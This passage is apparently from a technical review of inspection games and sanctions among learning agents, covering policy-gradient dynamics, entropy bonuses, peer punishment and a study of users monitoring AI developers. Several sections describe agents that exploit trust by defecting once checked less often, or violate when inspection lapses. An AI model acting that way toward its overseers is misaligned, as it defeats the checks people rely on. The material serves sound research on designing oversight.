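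An inspector whose reward comes from catching violations would commit to a different inspection rate. At 39%, agents still gain slightly by violating, so they all do, and the inspector earns 0.39 × 4 = 1.56 per action. At 41%, it would catch nobody and lose 0.41 per action. Whoever sets the inspection rate should therefore lose reward when violations occur and should not depend on catching them for reward.

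### Bystanders and trusted partners

In the models so far, inspectors and agents are separate groups. *A double-edged sword* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2015) models a single population whose members choose among three roles. Violators exploit others, punishers give up some of their own payoff to sanction violators and earn a reward for it, and bystanders do neither. Individuals sit on a square grid, interact with their neighbours and adapt over many rounds of simulation.

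Bystanders do better than punishers because they avoid the cost of punishing. Punishers do better than violators, and violators do better than bystanders. Over a wide range of payoffs, the three roles replace one another on the grid in an endless cycle. When the reward for punishing is low, punishers die out and violators take over. A higher reward lets punishers survive, but past a certain point, raising it causes bystanders to multiply and displace punishers. Bystanders benefit even though their own payoffs have not changed, because punishers reduce the number of violators who exploit them.

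Perc and Szolnoki then added punishers who give up only one third or two thirds as much payoff to punish, and who impose a proportionally smaller sanction and receive a proportionally smaller reward. These punishers competed better with bystanders, but violation was usually no lower than before, and often higher. It never disappeared in either version. A higher reward for catching violators, which lowers violation in Tsebelis's game, may therefore lower it less when the inspectors come from the population they inspect.

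Agents check less when checking lowers their payoff, even when they deal with the same partner repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, so an agent using it has to know what the partner did. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models each check as a deduction from the agent's payoff. In the model, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 per round, and a pair meets for 50 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat was much rarer when the deduction was 0.25 per check than when there was no deduction.

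Perret and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring. Their trusting agent plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by more than a set threshold (3 in most of their simulations), then cooperates and checks only one round in four. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Over 50 rounds, two such agents make about 15 checks each, while tit-for-tat players check every round. If each check deducts 0.25 points, a trusting agent keeps about 46 of the 50 points available, compared with 37.5 for a tit-for-tat player.

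An exploiter can take advantage of this by cooperating until it is trusted and then defecting. If its partner checks one round in four, the exploiter gets away with about four defections on average, which earn it at most 8 points before cooperation ends. In a long relationship, it would have earned far more by cooperating. So in the prisoner's dilemma, trusting agents were the most common type at intermediate checking costs. Adding them and the exploiters to the available strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost. When checking costs were high, agents that always defected became the most common. There was also less cooperation in this game when trusting agents checked one round in 25 than when they checked one in four.

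Trust was more useful when agents occasionally made mistakes. A tit-for-tat player punishes every accidental defection, and its partner then retaliates. A trusting agent doesn't check every move, so it overlooks some of these accidents. Trust increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when agents made mistakes in 2–3% of their moves.

These agents keep checking at a low rate because checks protect a valuable partnership, so a check can be worth making even if it finds nothing. The inspector in Tsebelis's game has no such stake in compliance.

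### A test with people

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play the inspection game in a Leipzig laboratory. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors. In every round, two potential thieves met, each with their own inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a thief. Each participant played 15 rounds with a sanction of 6 points and 15 with a sanction of 25, with new partners every round. About half the sessions started with the small sanction and the rest with the large one, so that the order would not distort the comparison.

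At equilibrium, people would steal 50% of the time (5/10) under both sanctions. Inspectors would check 83% of the time (5/6) under the small sanction and 20% of the time (5/25) under the large one.

Contrary to this prediction, participants stole less under the large sanction. Inspectors also checked less, as Tsebelis would expect, but not by as much as the equilibrium requires. Under the large sanction, they checked more than 20% of the time and thieves stole less than 50% of the time. Under the small sanction, inspectors checked less than the equilibrium requires and thieves stole more. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because they are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes.

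But fifteen rounds may have been too few for the full effect to appear. Tsebelis expects a larger sanction to reduce violations until inspectors have adjusted, and these inspectors were adjusting in the predicted direction. In each round they saw only the decision of the one person they were matched with, which made it hard to notice that theft had become rarer. With more rounds, the theft rate might have risen back towards 50%, or the inspectors might have stopped adjusting well short of the equilibrium.

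Field data on crime do not show which of these possibilities is correct. A 1978 review by Nagin found no rigorous confirmation of a deterrent effect, which Tsebelis took as indirect support for his argument, but Rauhut and Junker cite later studies both for and against such an effect. Legislators tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, which can hide a real deterrent effect. A simulation with artificial agents avoids that problem because the experimenter sets the sanction and can let both sides adapt for as long as necessary.

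## The view that the learning rule changes the outcome

Becker and Tsebelis disagree about the inspector, but both assume that agents eventually do whatever benefits them more. The third view is that the outcome also depends on how agents learn. The learning rule determines how fast an agent gives up an established behaviour, whether two learners that react to each other ever reach stable behaviour, and whether an agent tries an option that none of its peers uses.

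### Why policy gradient slows down near certainty

For the one-parameter agent introduced earlier, each policy gradient update changes θ by αx(1 − x)(g − qF) on average. If each update counts as α units of time, so that ten updates at α = 0.1 make one unit, θ changes at the rate x(1 − x)(g − qF). But a change in θ is not yet a change in behaviour. The sigmoid that turns θ into the violation rate x is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a small increase in θ raises x by only x(1 − x) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

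dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(g − qF).

The replicator equation contains the factor x(1 − x) only once. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* notes that policy gradient changes an agent's parameters by the same formula that the replicator equation applies to a population's shares. Converting those parameters back into probabilities introduces the second factor of x(1 − x).

The two equations always give the same direction of change and have the same resting points. They differ in speed, especially when an agent almost always does the same thing. Let s = qF − g be the average loss from violating. The table shows how long each rule takes to cut the violation rate to 50%, calculated from the equations.

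| Violation rate at the start | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1/s | 4.9/s |
| 90% | 2.2/s | 13/s |
| 99% | 4.6/s | 108/s |
| 99.9% | 6.9/s | 1,013/s |

The columns measure time in different units, so times can be compared only within a column. Falling to 50% takes about four times as long from 99% as from 75% under the replicator equation, and 22 times as long under policy gradient. With g = 4, F = 10 and q = 0.6, a violation loses the agent 2 on average. At α = 0.1, an agent that violates 99% of the time needs about 540 average updates to get down to 50%, and one that violates 99.9% of the time needs about 5,100. An operator who starts inspecting only after the agents have learned to violate may therefore see no effect for a long time, even if the expected sanction is well above the threshold.

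The last stretch towards full compliance is just as slow. When x is small, it falls roughly as 1/(st), so an agent must double its total training time to halve its violation rate, whereas under the replicator equation the rate halves at regular intervals. In *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) study the same flow for any number of actions. They prove that an agent facing fixed opponents always converges to its best response if there is only one, and that the gap to the best payoff shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. So with a fixed inspector, Becker's prediction still holds under this learning rule, although it can take much longer to come true.

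Some learning rules avoid this problem. In Cross learning, an agent raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin that this rule follows the replicator equation in the limit of very small steps. Hennes and colleagues recovered the same equation by changing one line of the policy gradient update so that it skips the flat ends of the sigmoid. Their version adapted faster than ordinary policy gradient when conditions changed, in simple games and in small versions of poker. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points to a third option, natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters.

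Commercial training probably falls somewhere in between. Adam, a widely used optimisation method, scales up the steps of parameters whose gradients have recently been small, which would undo part of the slowdown. The exact times in the table are therefore a poor guide to a real training run. But an agent that almost never complies still has few chances to learn how much reward compliance brings.

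### More than two options

If an agent can only violate or comply, any move away from violation is a move towards compliance. When there is a third option, policy gradient can first move the agent towards that instead. Suppose an agent can overuse a shared service heavily, overuse it slightly, or comply, and that sanctions make the expected payoffs −2, −1 and 0. If the agent starts with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, its average payoff is −1.89.

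Each option has its own parameter, which changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage over the average. The rate is 0.09 × 0.89 = 0.080 for slight overuse and 0.01 × 1.89 = 0.019 for compliance. Compliance has the larger advantage, but the agent tries it so rarely that slight overuse pulls further ahead. The agent first replaces heavy overuse with slight overuse, and compliance takes over only later. Under the replicator equation, compliance would gain on slight overuse from the start.

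Bernasconi and colleagues call such starting points bad initialisations. They prove that these exist whenever there are more than two actions, and describe exactly where they lie. Starting with equal probabilities is never a bad initialisation, so a new agent would move directly towards compliance. An agent with an established preference for violating, however, might stay at a milder violation for a long time. An operator who saw only that serious violations had ended could easily think the agent had finished learning.

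### Gradient learners facing an adaptive inspector

Now let the inspector learn by policy gradient as well. Its probability of checking, q, follows the same kind of equation as x:

dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(g − qF)

dq/dt = q²(1 − q)²(rx − k).

The mixed equilibrium is still at x = k/r and q = g/F, or 20% and 40% in the usual example. As under the replicator equation, the two learners circle this point without reaching it. One quantity stays constant along their path, so every cycle is the same, and the violation rate averages k/r over each cycle by the same argument as before.

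For small deviations from the equilibrium, the period is 2π/ω, where

ω = √(Fr) · x(1 − x) · q(1 − q)

under policy gradient. With the example's values, ω is about 0.27. Under the replicator equation, ω is √(Fr · x(1 − x) · q(1 − q)), or about 1.39. The next table compares the two rules, again by calculation from the equations. The larger cycles start with both probabilities at 50%.

| | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
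|---|---|---|
| Period of a small cycle | 4.5 | 23 |
| Average violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Range of violation rate, F = 10 | 3–53% | 7–53% |
| Range of violation rate, F = 100 | below one in a trillion to almost 100% | 0.3–99% |

At α = 0.1, a period of 23 is about 230 updates. The most important difference is in the last row, where gradient learners slow down as they approach zero violations and turn back at 0.3%. Tsebelis's claim that the sanction does not affect the average violation rate therefore holds for both rules, but the claim that a large sanction can eliminate violations depends on imitation.

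If the inspector learns faster than the agents, the cycles get shorter but do not end. The single inspector in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model avoided cycles because it responded immediately to the current violation rate, whereas a gradient learner always starts from its previous policy, however large its steps.

If an organisation freezes both models mid-cycle and deploys them, each keeps the probabilities it had at that moment. In the example, the frozen agent could violate anywhere from 7% to 53% of the time. The inspector's checking rate is also fixed, so whether it is high enough to deter an agent that learns later depends on when in the cycle training stopped.

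### Why finite steps make the cycles grow

The equations assume infinitely small steps, but real updates are finite. Near the mixed equilibrium, with each axis suitably scaled, the equations move the pair of learners at right angles to their deviation from it. Following this direction continuously would trace a circle. With finite updates, the pair instead takes a short straight step along the tangent, which ends slightly outside the circle, and the next step starts from there.

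The eigenvalues of the update give the size of this effect. An eigenvalue is a factor by which one update multiplies a small deviation. If both sides update at the same time, the eigenvalues are 1 + iαω and 1 − iαω, where i is the square root of −1. The imaginary part turns the deviation, and the absolute value stretches it by

√(1 + α²ω²),

which is greater than 1 for every learning rate above zero. At α = 0.1, a deviation in the example grows by about 9% per lap. At α = 1, it more than doubles.

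This growth depends on simultaneous updates. If the agent updates first and the inspector then responds to the agent's new policy, the eigenvalues have an absolute value of exactly 1 at moderate learning rates, and small cycles neither grow nor shrink. A designer who trains an auditor alongside the model it audits could stop these cycles from growing by alternating their updates, but the two would still not settle.

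*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* reports the outward spiral in rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium is also mixed. A policy gradient agent trained against itself drifted slowly away from equal probabilities. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when two populations of gradient learners play any two-player game in continuous time, no mixed state attracts all the paths that start near it. They also ran 50 experiments in rock-paper-scissors with a learning rate of 0.1, each with ten starting points close together. After 10,000 steps the learners had scattered over the whole range of strategies, which they take as evidence of chaos. Chaos is impossible in the continuous-time inspection game because its equations have only two variables and closed paths, but it might be possible in a game with more than two options per side.

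A learner can avoid the spiral by anticipating its opponent. An agent using learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) predicts its opponent's next policy gradient step and accounts for it when choosing its own. In the same rock-paper-scissors simulations, LOLA agents spiralled quickly inwards to the equilibrium. An inspector could similarly consider how its inspection rate will affect later violations, which the inspector in Tsebelis's model does not do. But in a game of conflict over food, two LOLA learners each chose to fight 70% of the time, more than the equilibrium rate, which left both worse off.

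### What an entropy bonus changes

Designers often add an entropy bonus during training to stop an agent from settling on one action too early. Entropy is zero when an agent always does the same thing and highest when it chooses at random. If the bonus has weight w, the bracket in the agent's update changes from g − qF to

g − qF − wθ.

When violations are rare, θ is negative and the extra term pushes x back up; when they are common, it pushes x down. With a fixed inspector, the agent settles where θ = (g − qF)/w. At q = 0.6, F = 10 and w = 1, this gives θ = −2, so the agent still violates 12% of the time even though each violation loses it 2 on average. To get violations below 1%, the expected sanction would have to exceed the gain by 4.6. The violation rate therefore falls smoothly as the sanction rises, instead of switching from violation to compliance at the deterrence threshold.

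If the inspector is adaptive and both sides receive the bonus, the two learners no longer circle. After a small deviation, they spiral back to a stable point, where the logarithm of the inspector's odds of checking is (rx − k)/w. The table shows the violation rate at this point, calculated for the usual example.

| Weight of the bonus | F = 10 | F = 20 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average over a cycle) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
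| 0.1 | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| 1 | 22% | 6% | 0.1% |

When the bonus has a weight of 1, the size of the sanction strongly affects violations, contrary to Tsebelis's result. An inspector that finds no violations loses 1 per check and would normally stop checking. But the bonus rewards some randomness, so the inspector still checks about 27% of actions, which in effect makes it partly fixed rather than fully adaptive. Agents therefore face an expected sanction of at least 0.27F. At F = 10 that is 2.7, less than the gain of 4 from violating, and the bonus does nothing to reduce violations. At F = 20 it is 5.4, enough to make violating unprofitable even when the inspector has nothing to catch.

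At a bonus weight of 0.1, an inspector with nothing to catch would check fewer than one action in 20,000. The sanction then has little effect, and Tsebelis's result nearly holds. The learning rate must also stay below about 0.55, or finite steps push outward more strongly than the bonus pulls inward. At a weight of 1, the learning rate can be as high as about 3.1. But a weight of 1 is large in this game because it equals the cost of a check, so an operator cannot assume that an ordinary training setup will make sanctions effective.

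Like gradient learners, agents that imitate others should settle at a stable point in the inspection game if they occasionally switch strategy at random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* matches policy updates that include entropy with the replicator-mutator equation, which describes such imitators. Constant experimentation stabilises the outcome, however the agents adapt.

### When a strategy seems to have disappeared

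In the finite populations that Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated, violation could disappear permanently once no violators were left to copy. Gradient learners don't lose options this way, because each agent's own policy includes every option and a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. An agent can therefore try compliance even if all its peers violate.

Inspectors can also learn slowly. Suppose all agents violate and the inspector has almost stopped checking. Each check would now gain the inspector 4, so it will learn to check again, but about as slowly as trained agents relapse once inspections end. An operator might mistake this long period of violation for the final state.

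*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* shows what such near-certainty does to a large population. In its simulations, 200,000 policy gradient agents met in random pairs and learned from every encounter. In rock-paper-scissors, the agents at first changed strategy erratically. Then more and more of them became stuck playing one action almost every time, which split the population into a rock group, a paper group and a scissors group. A few agents kept escaping towards whichever action beat the largest group, so the majority slowly rotated through the three actions. In the game over food, most agents ended up either almost always fighting or almost always yielding, while the population average matched the mixed equilibrium.

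Under policy gradient, agents that violate 20% of the time react quickly to a change in the expected sanction, while agents that violate nearly always barely react. The right response to a 20% violation rate therefore depends on whether all agents violate occasionally or one in five violates nearly always. In the second case, replacing or retraining the persistent violators may work better than inspecting everyone more often.

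### When the sanction depends on the other learners

In the cases discussed so far, someone sets the size of the sanction. An agent that commits a violation can also lose out because others leave it or stop cooperating with it. How much it loses then depends on what kinds of agents are in the population, and the learning rule influences that too.

Russell and colleagues studied this in a prisoner's dilemma in which agents can change partners. An agent gains b if its partner cooperates, and gains c by defecting, whatever its partner does. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each draws a new partner at random.

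An agent that defects always gets a random new partner. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and the partners it keeps tend to be the more cooperative ones. In the next round, its partner is therefore more likely to cooperate, by an amount equal to the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Over two rounds, cooperating pays if

b × variance > 2c.

The left side corresponds to the expected sanction, and the right side is the gain from violating in both rounds. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half cooperate 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, losing a good partner then lowers an agent's payoff by 0.48 on average, more than the gain of 0.2. If all agents cooperate exactly half the time, the variance is zero. An agent then loses nothing by leaving a partner, because the next one is equally likely to cooperate,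 and all the agents learn to defect.

Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation initially rises if the variance is high enough and the learning rate low enough. They also show that the reverse rule, under which only pairs of defectors stay together, has the same effect over two rounds. Under this rule, a defector risks getting stuck with another defector. When agents always stayed with their partner or always switched, defection became dominant.

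A higher learning rate can create variance in how often agents cooperate. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that all started with a cooperation rate of 50%. The agents' rates stayed close together when updates were small, but with larger updates, chance events pulled them apart and a group of cooperators formed. In the main simulations, the agents started with a variance of 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 that the formula requires, yet a cooperating group still formed alongside a defecting one. Chance probably supplied the missing variance. The average equations leave out chance and would have predicted the wrong outcome here, so other calculations that leave it out could be wrong too.

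Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that differences in learning rates can determine whether agents cooperate. Their 2,500 agents all play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Each agent has a probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated, which Wolfe and Plotkin call reciprocity, and a probability of cooperating after its partner defected, which they call forgiveness. After each round of games, every agent adjusts both probabilities in the direction that most increases its own average payoff.

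An agent that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner responds strongly enough, meaning that the partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than c/b. This is the deterrence threshold again, with the partner's withdrawal of cooperation as the sanction. In the main simulations, c/b was 0.5.

When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness first collapsed in both populations, because most agents could gain by cooperating less. In the uniform population, reciprocity fell too. In the varied population, some slow learners still had high reciprocity when forgiveness reached its minimum. Their presence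 made cooperation beneficial for the other agents, whose strategies then moved towards theirs.

To test whether this early phase determined the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. The varied population still reached cooperation when its agents were all given the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection when its agents were given varied rates. Wolfe and Plotkin also disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations for each type. The varied populations always returned to full reciprocity, and the uniform ones never did.

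A company that deploys thousands of agents with the same training settings would resemble the uniform population, which is the less favourable case. But Wolfe and Plotkin also found that a little random noise in the updates led a uniform population to cooperate, and real training is noisy. They updated the probabilities directly instead of through a sigmoid, so their agents did not learn more slowly as those probabilities neared 0 or 1. With a sigmoid, agents that started out strongly reciprocal would change slowly even at an ordinary learning rate. This might preserve cooperation in the same way, or it might keep defectors from learning to cooperate.

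### Users who check AI systems

Simulations that give imitators and reinforcement learners the same payoffs allow a more direct comparison. Zheng and colleagues review a public goods game on a grid in which Q-learning agents began to cooperate at a substantially lower multiplier than imitators. But the Q-learners could consider how many of their neighbours contributed and the payoffs in later rounds. The lower threshold may be due to this information and foresight rather than to how the agents updated their choices.

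*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that includes both monitoring and a sanction. Developers choose between a safe and an unsafe AI system, and users choose whether to adopt it and how often to check it. Each pair meets for ten rounds. A developer earns 4 per round in which the user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs it 0.5 per round, and an institution fines it 0.1 per round of unsafe use. The fine alone is too small to deter developers, who still save 0.4 per round with an unsafe system after paying it.

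Some users always adopt and some never do. The others begin by adopting and checking, and stop adopting when they find that the system is unsafe. Some of these check every round as long as the system is safe. Others, as in the model of Perret and colleagues, trust the developer after three safe rounds and then check only one round in four. A third type also checks every round while the system is safe but, after three unsafe rounds, checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

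Unsafe developers are sanctioned by losing these watchful users. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from anyone who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from a user who always adopts, but averages only 0.39 from a watchful user, who leaves after the first of ten rounds. If everyone else always adopts, safe development earns more once watchful users make up about 11% of the population. But each user would rather leave the checking to others. With a safe developer, a user who always checks bears the full monitoring cost every round, while a trusting user bears a little under half as much and a user who always adopts bears none.

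Bashir and colleagues first let both populations follow the replicator equation, starting with equal shares of every strategy. When the monitoring cost was low, all developers soon offered safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users eventually stopped adopting the systems.

They then gave the same payoffs to 100 users and 100 developers who learned by Q-learning, and averaged 50 simulations per setting. With a learning rate of 0.05 and random choices 1% of the time, developers stayed safe at a monitoring cost of 1, where safety had collapsed in the replicator populations. Safety weakened at a cost of 1.5 and collapsed at 2. These limits were different in the other settings.

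| Learning rate | Random choices | Result for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | Safe at a cost of 1, unsafe at 2 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 56% still safe at a cost of 2 |
| 0.2 | 1% | All unsafe at a cost of 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | All unsafe at a cost of 1 |

Learning from one's own rewards is not enough to make safety more robust, because Q-learners that learned fast and rarely experimented failed at the same monitoring cost as the replicator populations. Bashir and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of slower learners that experimented more to the coexistence of several user strategies, which this way of learning helps to preserve. This fits the inspection game, where the experimentation encouraged by the entropy bonus also kept some checking going after it was no longer worthwhile.

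Random choice cannot be the whole explanation, though. With five strategies to choose from and random choices 10% of the time, it guarantees that at least 6% of users are watchful, about half the share needed to make safety worthwhile. The other watchful users must have chosen to check because of what they had learned. Random choices probably helped by letting users who had stopped checking relearn its value.

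The comparison also varies experimentation along with the learning rule, since the Q-learners always experimented and the replicator populations never did. Bashir and colleagues studied imitators that experiment, but only in the limit where experiments are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next experiment. Imitators that experimented 1% or 10% of the time might have done as well as the Q-learners. The results also do not show how long users who learn by policy gradient would take to resume checking, because policy gradient slows down when an agent is nearly certain to choose one action, and Q-learning does not slow down in this way. To separate these effects, someone would have to run imitators and policy gradient agents in the same inspection game, with the same amount of experimentation and enough time for the slower learners to respond.

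## Whether learning agents will pay to sanction each other

In most of the schemes so far, someone other than the agents funded the sanctions. When agents share a resource and no authority oversees them, they can only sanction each other, and each sanction lowers the payoff of the agent that imposes it. If a sanction works, the whole group benefits from the violator's better behaviour, including members that never sanctioned anyone. An agent therefore does best by complying and leaving the sanctioning to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. The bystanders that displaced punishers in Perc and Szolnoki's simulation were free riders of this kind.

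### When punishers survive under imitation

In this version of the public goods game, with five agents and a multiplier of 3, some members are punishers, who contribute and also pay to sanction violators. With peer sanctions, each punisher pays 0.2 to take 0.6 from each violator in its group. With pooled punishment, each punisher pays 0.2 into a common fund before anyone contributes. For each payment, the fund takes a total of 0.6 from the violators, split equally among them. The table applies the payoff formulas from *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Huhh, 2018) to groups with two punishers.

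| Payoff | One violator, either scheme | No violator, peer sanctions | No violator, pooled punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 1.2 | – | – |
| Complier that does not punish | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Punisher | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Both schemes deter violations because a violator earns less than the 2.0 it would have earned by complying. But an agent that complies and leaves punishment to others always earns at least as much as one that punishes, and usually earns more.

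Peer sanctions and pooled punishment fail in different ways when agents imitate each other. With peer sanctions, punishers and other compliers earn the same once violators are gone, so their numbers drift at random, and violators can return when punishers happen to be few. With pooled punishment, punishers pay the fee even if nobody violates, so the other compliers steadily displace them. Huhh proves that pooled punishers who always contribute cannot establish lasting cooperation in a population that otherwise contains only violators and compliers.

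Huhh also describes two earlier models in which punishers survive. In the first, by Hauert and colleagues (2007), individuals can leave the game for a fixed payoff. Those who leave displace violators, and compliers and punishers then displace those who left. Punishers survive this way with peer sanctions, but with pooled punishment the population keeps cycling because compliers still outcompete them. In the second, by Sigmund and colleagues (2010), sanctions also apply to members who do not pay into the fund. This suits pooled punishment well because the fee is due before the game, so members can see who has not paid even when nobody violates.

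Huhh's own solution is a skeptical punisher, which pays the fee but contributes only with a probability equal to the share of its fellow members who also paid. If four skeptics share a group with one complier that did not pay, each skeptic contributes three times out of four and the complier earns 1.4 on average. In a group where all five paid, each earns 2 minus the fee, so skipping the fee no longer gives an advantage. However, skeptics can displace violators only if at least two appear at the same time, and the sanction must be mild because skeptics themselves withhold contributions when few others have paid. The solution also works less well in larger populations.

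### Why a gradient learner unlearns sanctioning

Agents that learn from their own rewards have a further difficulty, which is that the benefit of a sanction arrives late. Suppose an agent can pay 1 to impose a sanction of 3 whenever its partner violates. Let y be its probability of doing so, and let a parameter φ determine y through the sigmoid, just as θ determines the violation rate x. In the current round, sanctioning changes the agent's expected payoff by −xy, so the average policy gradient update is

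φ ← φ − α x y(1 − y).

This can only lower φ. With α = 0.1 and a partner that always violates, y falls from 50% to 10% in about 130 updates and to 1% in about 1,100. With a partner that rarely violates, y falls much more slowly because there is little to sanction. Agents therefore stop sanctioning soonest when violations are common, which is when the group most needs sanctions.

The update doesn't account for the sanction's effect on the partner. If the partner is also a policy gradient agent with α = 0.1 and violates half the time, a sanction of 3 lowers its θ by 0.15 and its violation rate by about 3.7 percentage points. If each violation lowers the sanctioner's payoff by 2, the sanctioner gains an average of about 0.075 per later encounter. After 14 encounters, these gains exceed what it gave up to impose the sanction, provided the effect lasts that long.

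How much the agent values these savings depends on its discount factor δ, a number below 1 by which it multiplies a reward once for each round it has to wait. The savings are worth 0.075 · δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the reward of 1 the agent gives up to sanction only if δ is above about 0.93. At 0.9, a common setting, they are worth 0.68 and the agent stops sanctioning.

In a larger group, most of the benefit of a sanction goes to agents that did not pay for it. If the violator meets one of four possible partners at random in each round, three quarters of the savings go to the three partners other than the sanctioner. The sanctioner then needs 54 rounds to recover its cost, and δ has to be above 0.98 for the sanction to be worthwhile.

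Even a very patient agent may not learn the later benefit of sanctioning. Training usually divides experience into episodes, and standard methods credit an action only with rewards from the same episode. If the partner learns between episodes, the sanction gets no credit for the partner's better behaviour. The agent can learn that sanctioning is worthwhile only if its partner responds to the sanction within the episode, or if something else rewards the sanction sooner.

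### Paying agents to punish

Reputation might be such a reward if others prefer partners who punish violators. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* with five agents that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the start of an episode, each agent either gets a random partner or picks one based on everyone's reputation, and each pair then plays ten rounds. Agents can punish after each round. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner, and in third-party punishment, a randomly drawn agent judges a game it did not play in.

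Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowers it by 1. Punishing a defector raises it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowers it by 3. Agents learn by a form of Q-learning, with separate neural networks estimating the Q-values for choosing partners, playing and punishing.

In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 10 and its target's by 3. An agent that punishes a defector gets 7 back in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 back in the other, for a net gain of 2. The researchers ran both versions 20 times for 2,000 episodes, with direct punishment, third-party punishment or both, and with or without partner choice.

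When punishing brought a net loss, agents stopped punishing and every combination ended in defection, even though punishing improved an agent's reputation twice as much as cooperating did. Part of the reason may be that agents choose partners only once per episode, so a better reputation brings extra games only later, and extra games are worth little when most partners defect. Agents also had no direct information about whether someone had just punished them, so they could not respond within the episode.

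When punishing brought a net gain, every combination led to cooperation. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But populations with direct punishment earned the most in total, especially if they could also choose partners. The difference in earnings came from agents mistakenly punishing cooperators, which destroyed 13 points each time. Agents with direct punishment often did this at first, but they had learned to punish only defectors by the time cooperation took off, around episode 350. Agents with third-party punishment began to cooperate earlier, so they had fewer chances to learn whom to punish, and they were still punishing some cooperators at the end.

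About 10% of agents under direct punishment kept defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute this to punishment declining as defectors became rarer, but their explanation is uncertain because they did not measure the chance that a given defection is punished. Deterrence depends on that chance, which can stay high while the total number of punishments falls.

The net reward for punishing also has to be smaller than the sanction, or two agents could profit from staging violations and taking turns punishing each other. Here a punisher gains 2 points and its target loses 3, so the pair would lose 1 point per punishment. With a net reward of 4, they would gain 1 point instead.

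### Making punishment automatic

A designer can also take the decision to punish away from the agents. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, did this with 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid. Each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and sees how many agents in its neighbourhood cooperated, itself included. Defecting gains 0.1 per neighbour. In each round, every cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and it loses some payoff for each one it punishes. An agent can avoid this loss only by defecting, so no agent can choose to cooperate and leave the punishing to others, and the loss makes cooperating less attractive.

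Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only a little, cooperation rose gradually with the size of the sanction. When it reduced that payoff a lot, cooperation jumped once the sanction was large enough. With a loss of 0.4 per punishment, cooperation died out at a sanction of 0.62 and took over at 0.63. Below the jump, punishment reduced cooperation from 47% to almost nothing.

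The payoffs may explain this. The table shows how much an agent gains in the current round by complying rather than violating, when the sanction is 1 and the cost is 0.525.

| Complying neighbours | Average gain from complying |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −0.52 |
| 0 | −0.82 |

When an agent's four neighbours all comply, any of them may punish it for violating, and it has nobody to punish if it complies. When they all violate, it can violate without being punished, whereas complying would oblige it to punish all four. Both situations reinforce themselves, and at these values Zhao and colleagues saw some runs end in cooperation and others in almost complete defection. In the successful runs, cooperation first declined, but small clusters of cooperators survived and then spread across the grid. The agents had learned to cooperate if at least two of the five agents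 in their neighbourhood had just done so. This rule is more cooperative than the table would suggest, probably because the agents also valued later rounds.

Whether the agents cooperated at a given cost of punishing also depended on what the cost had been before. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost until cooperation collapsed and then lowered it again, cooperation did not return at the cost where it had collapsed. An operator who makes punishing slightly too expensive may therefore have to lower the cost by much more than the original increase to restore cooperation.

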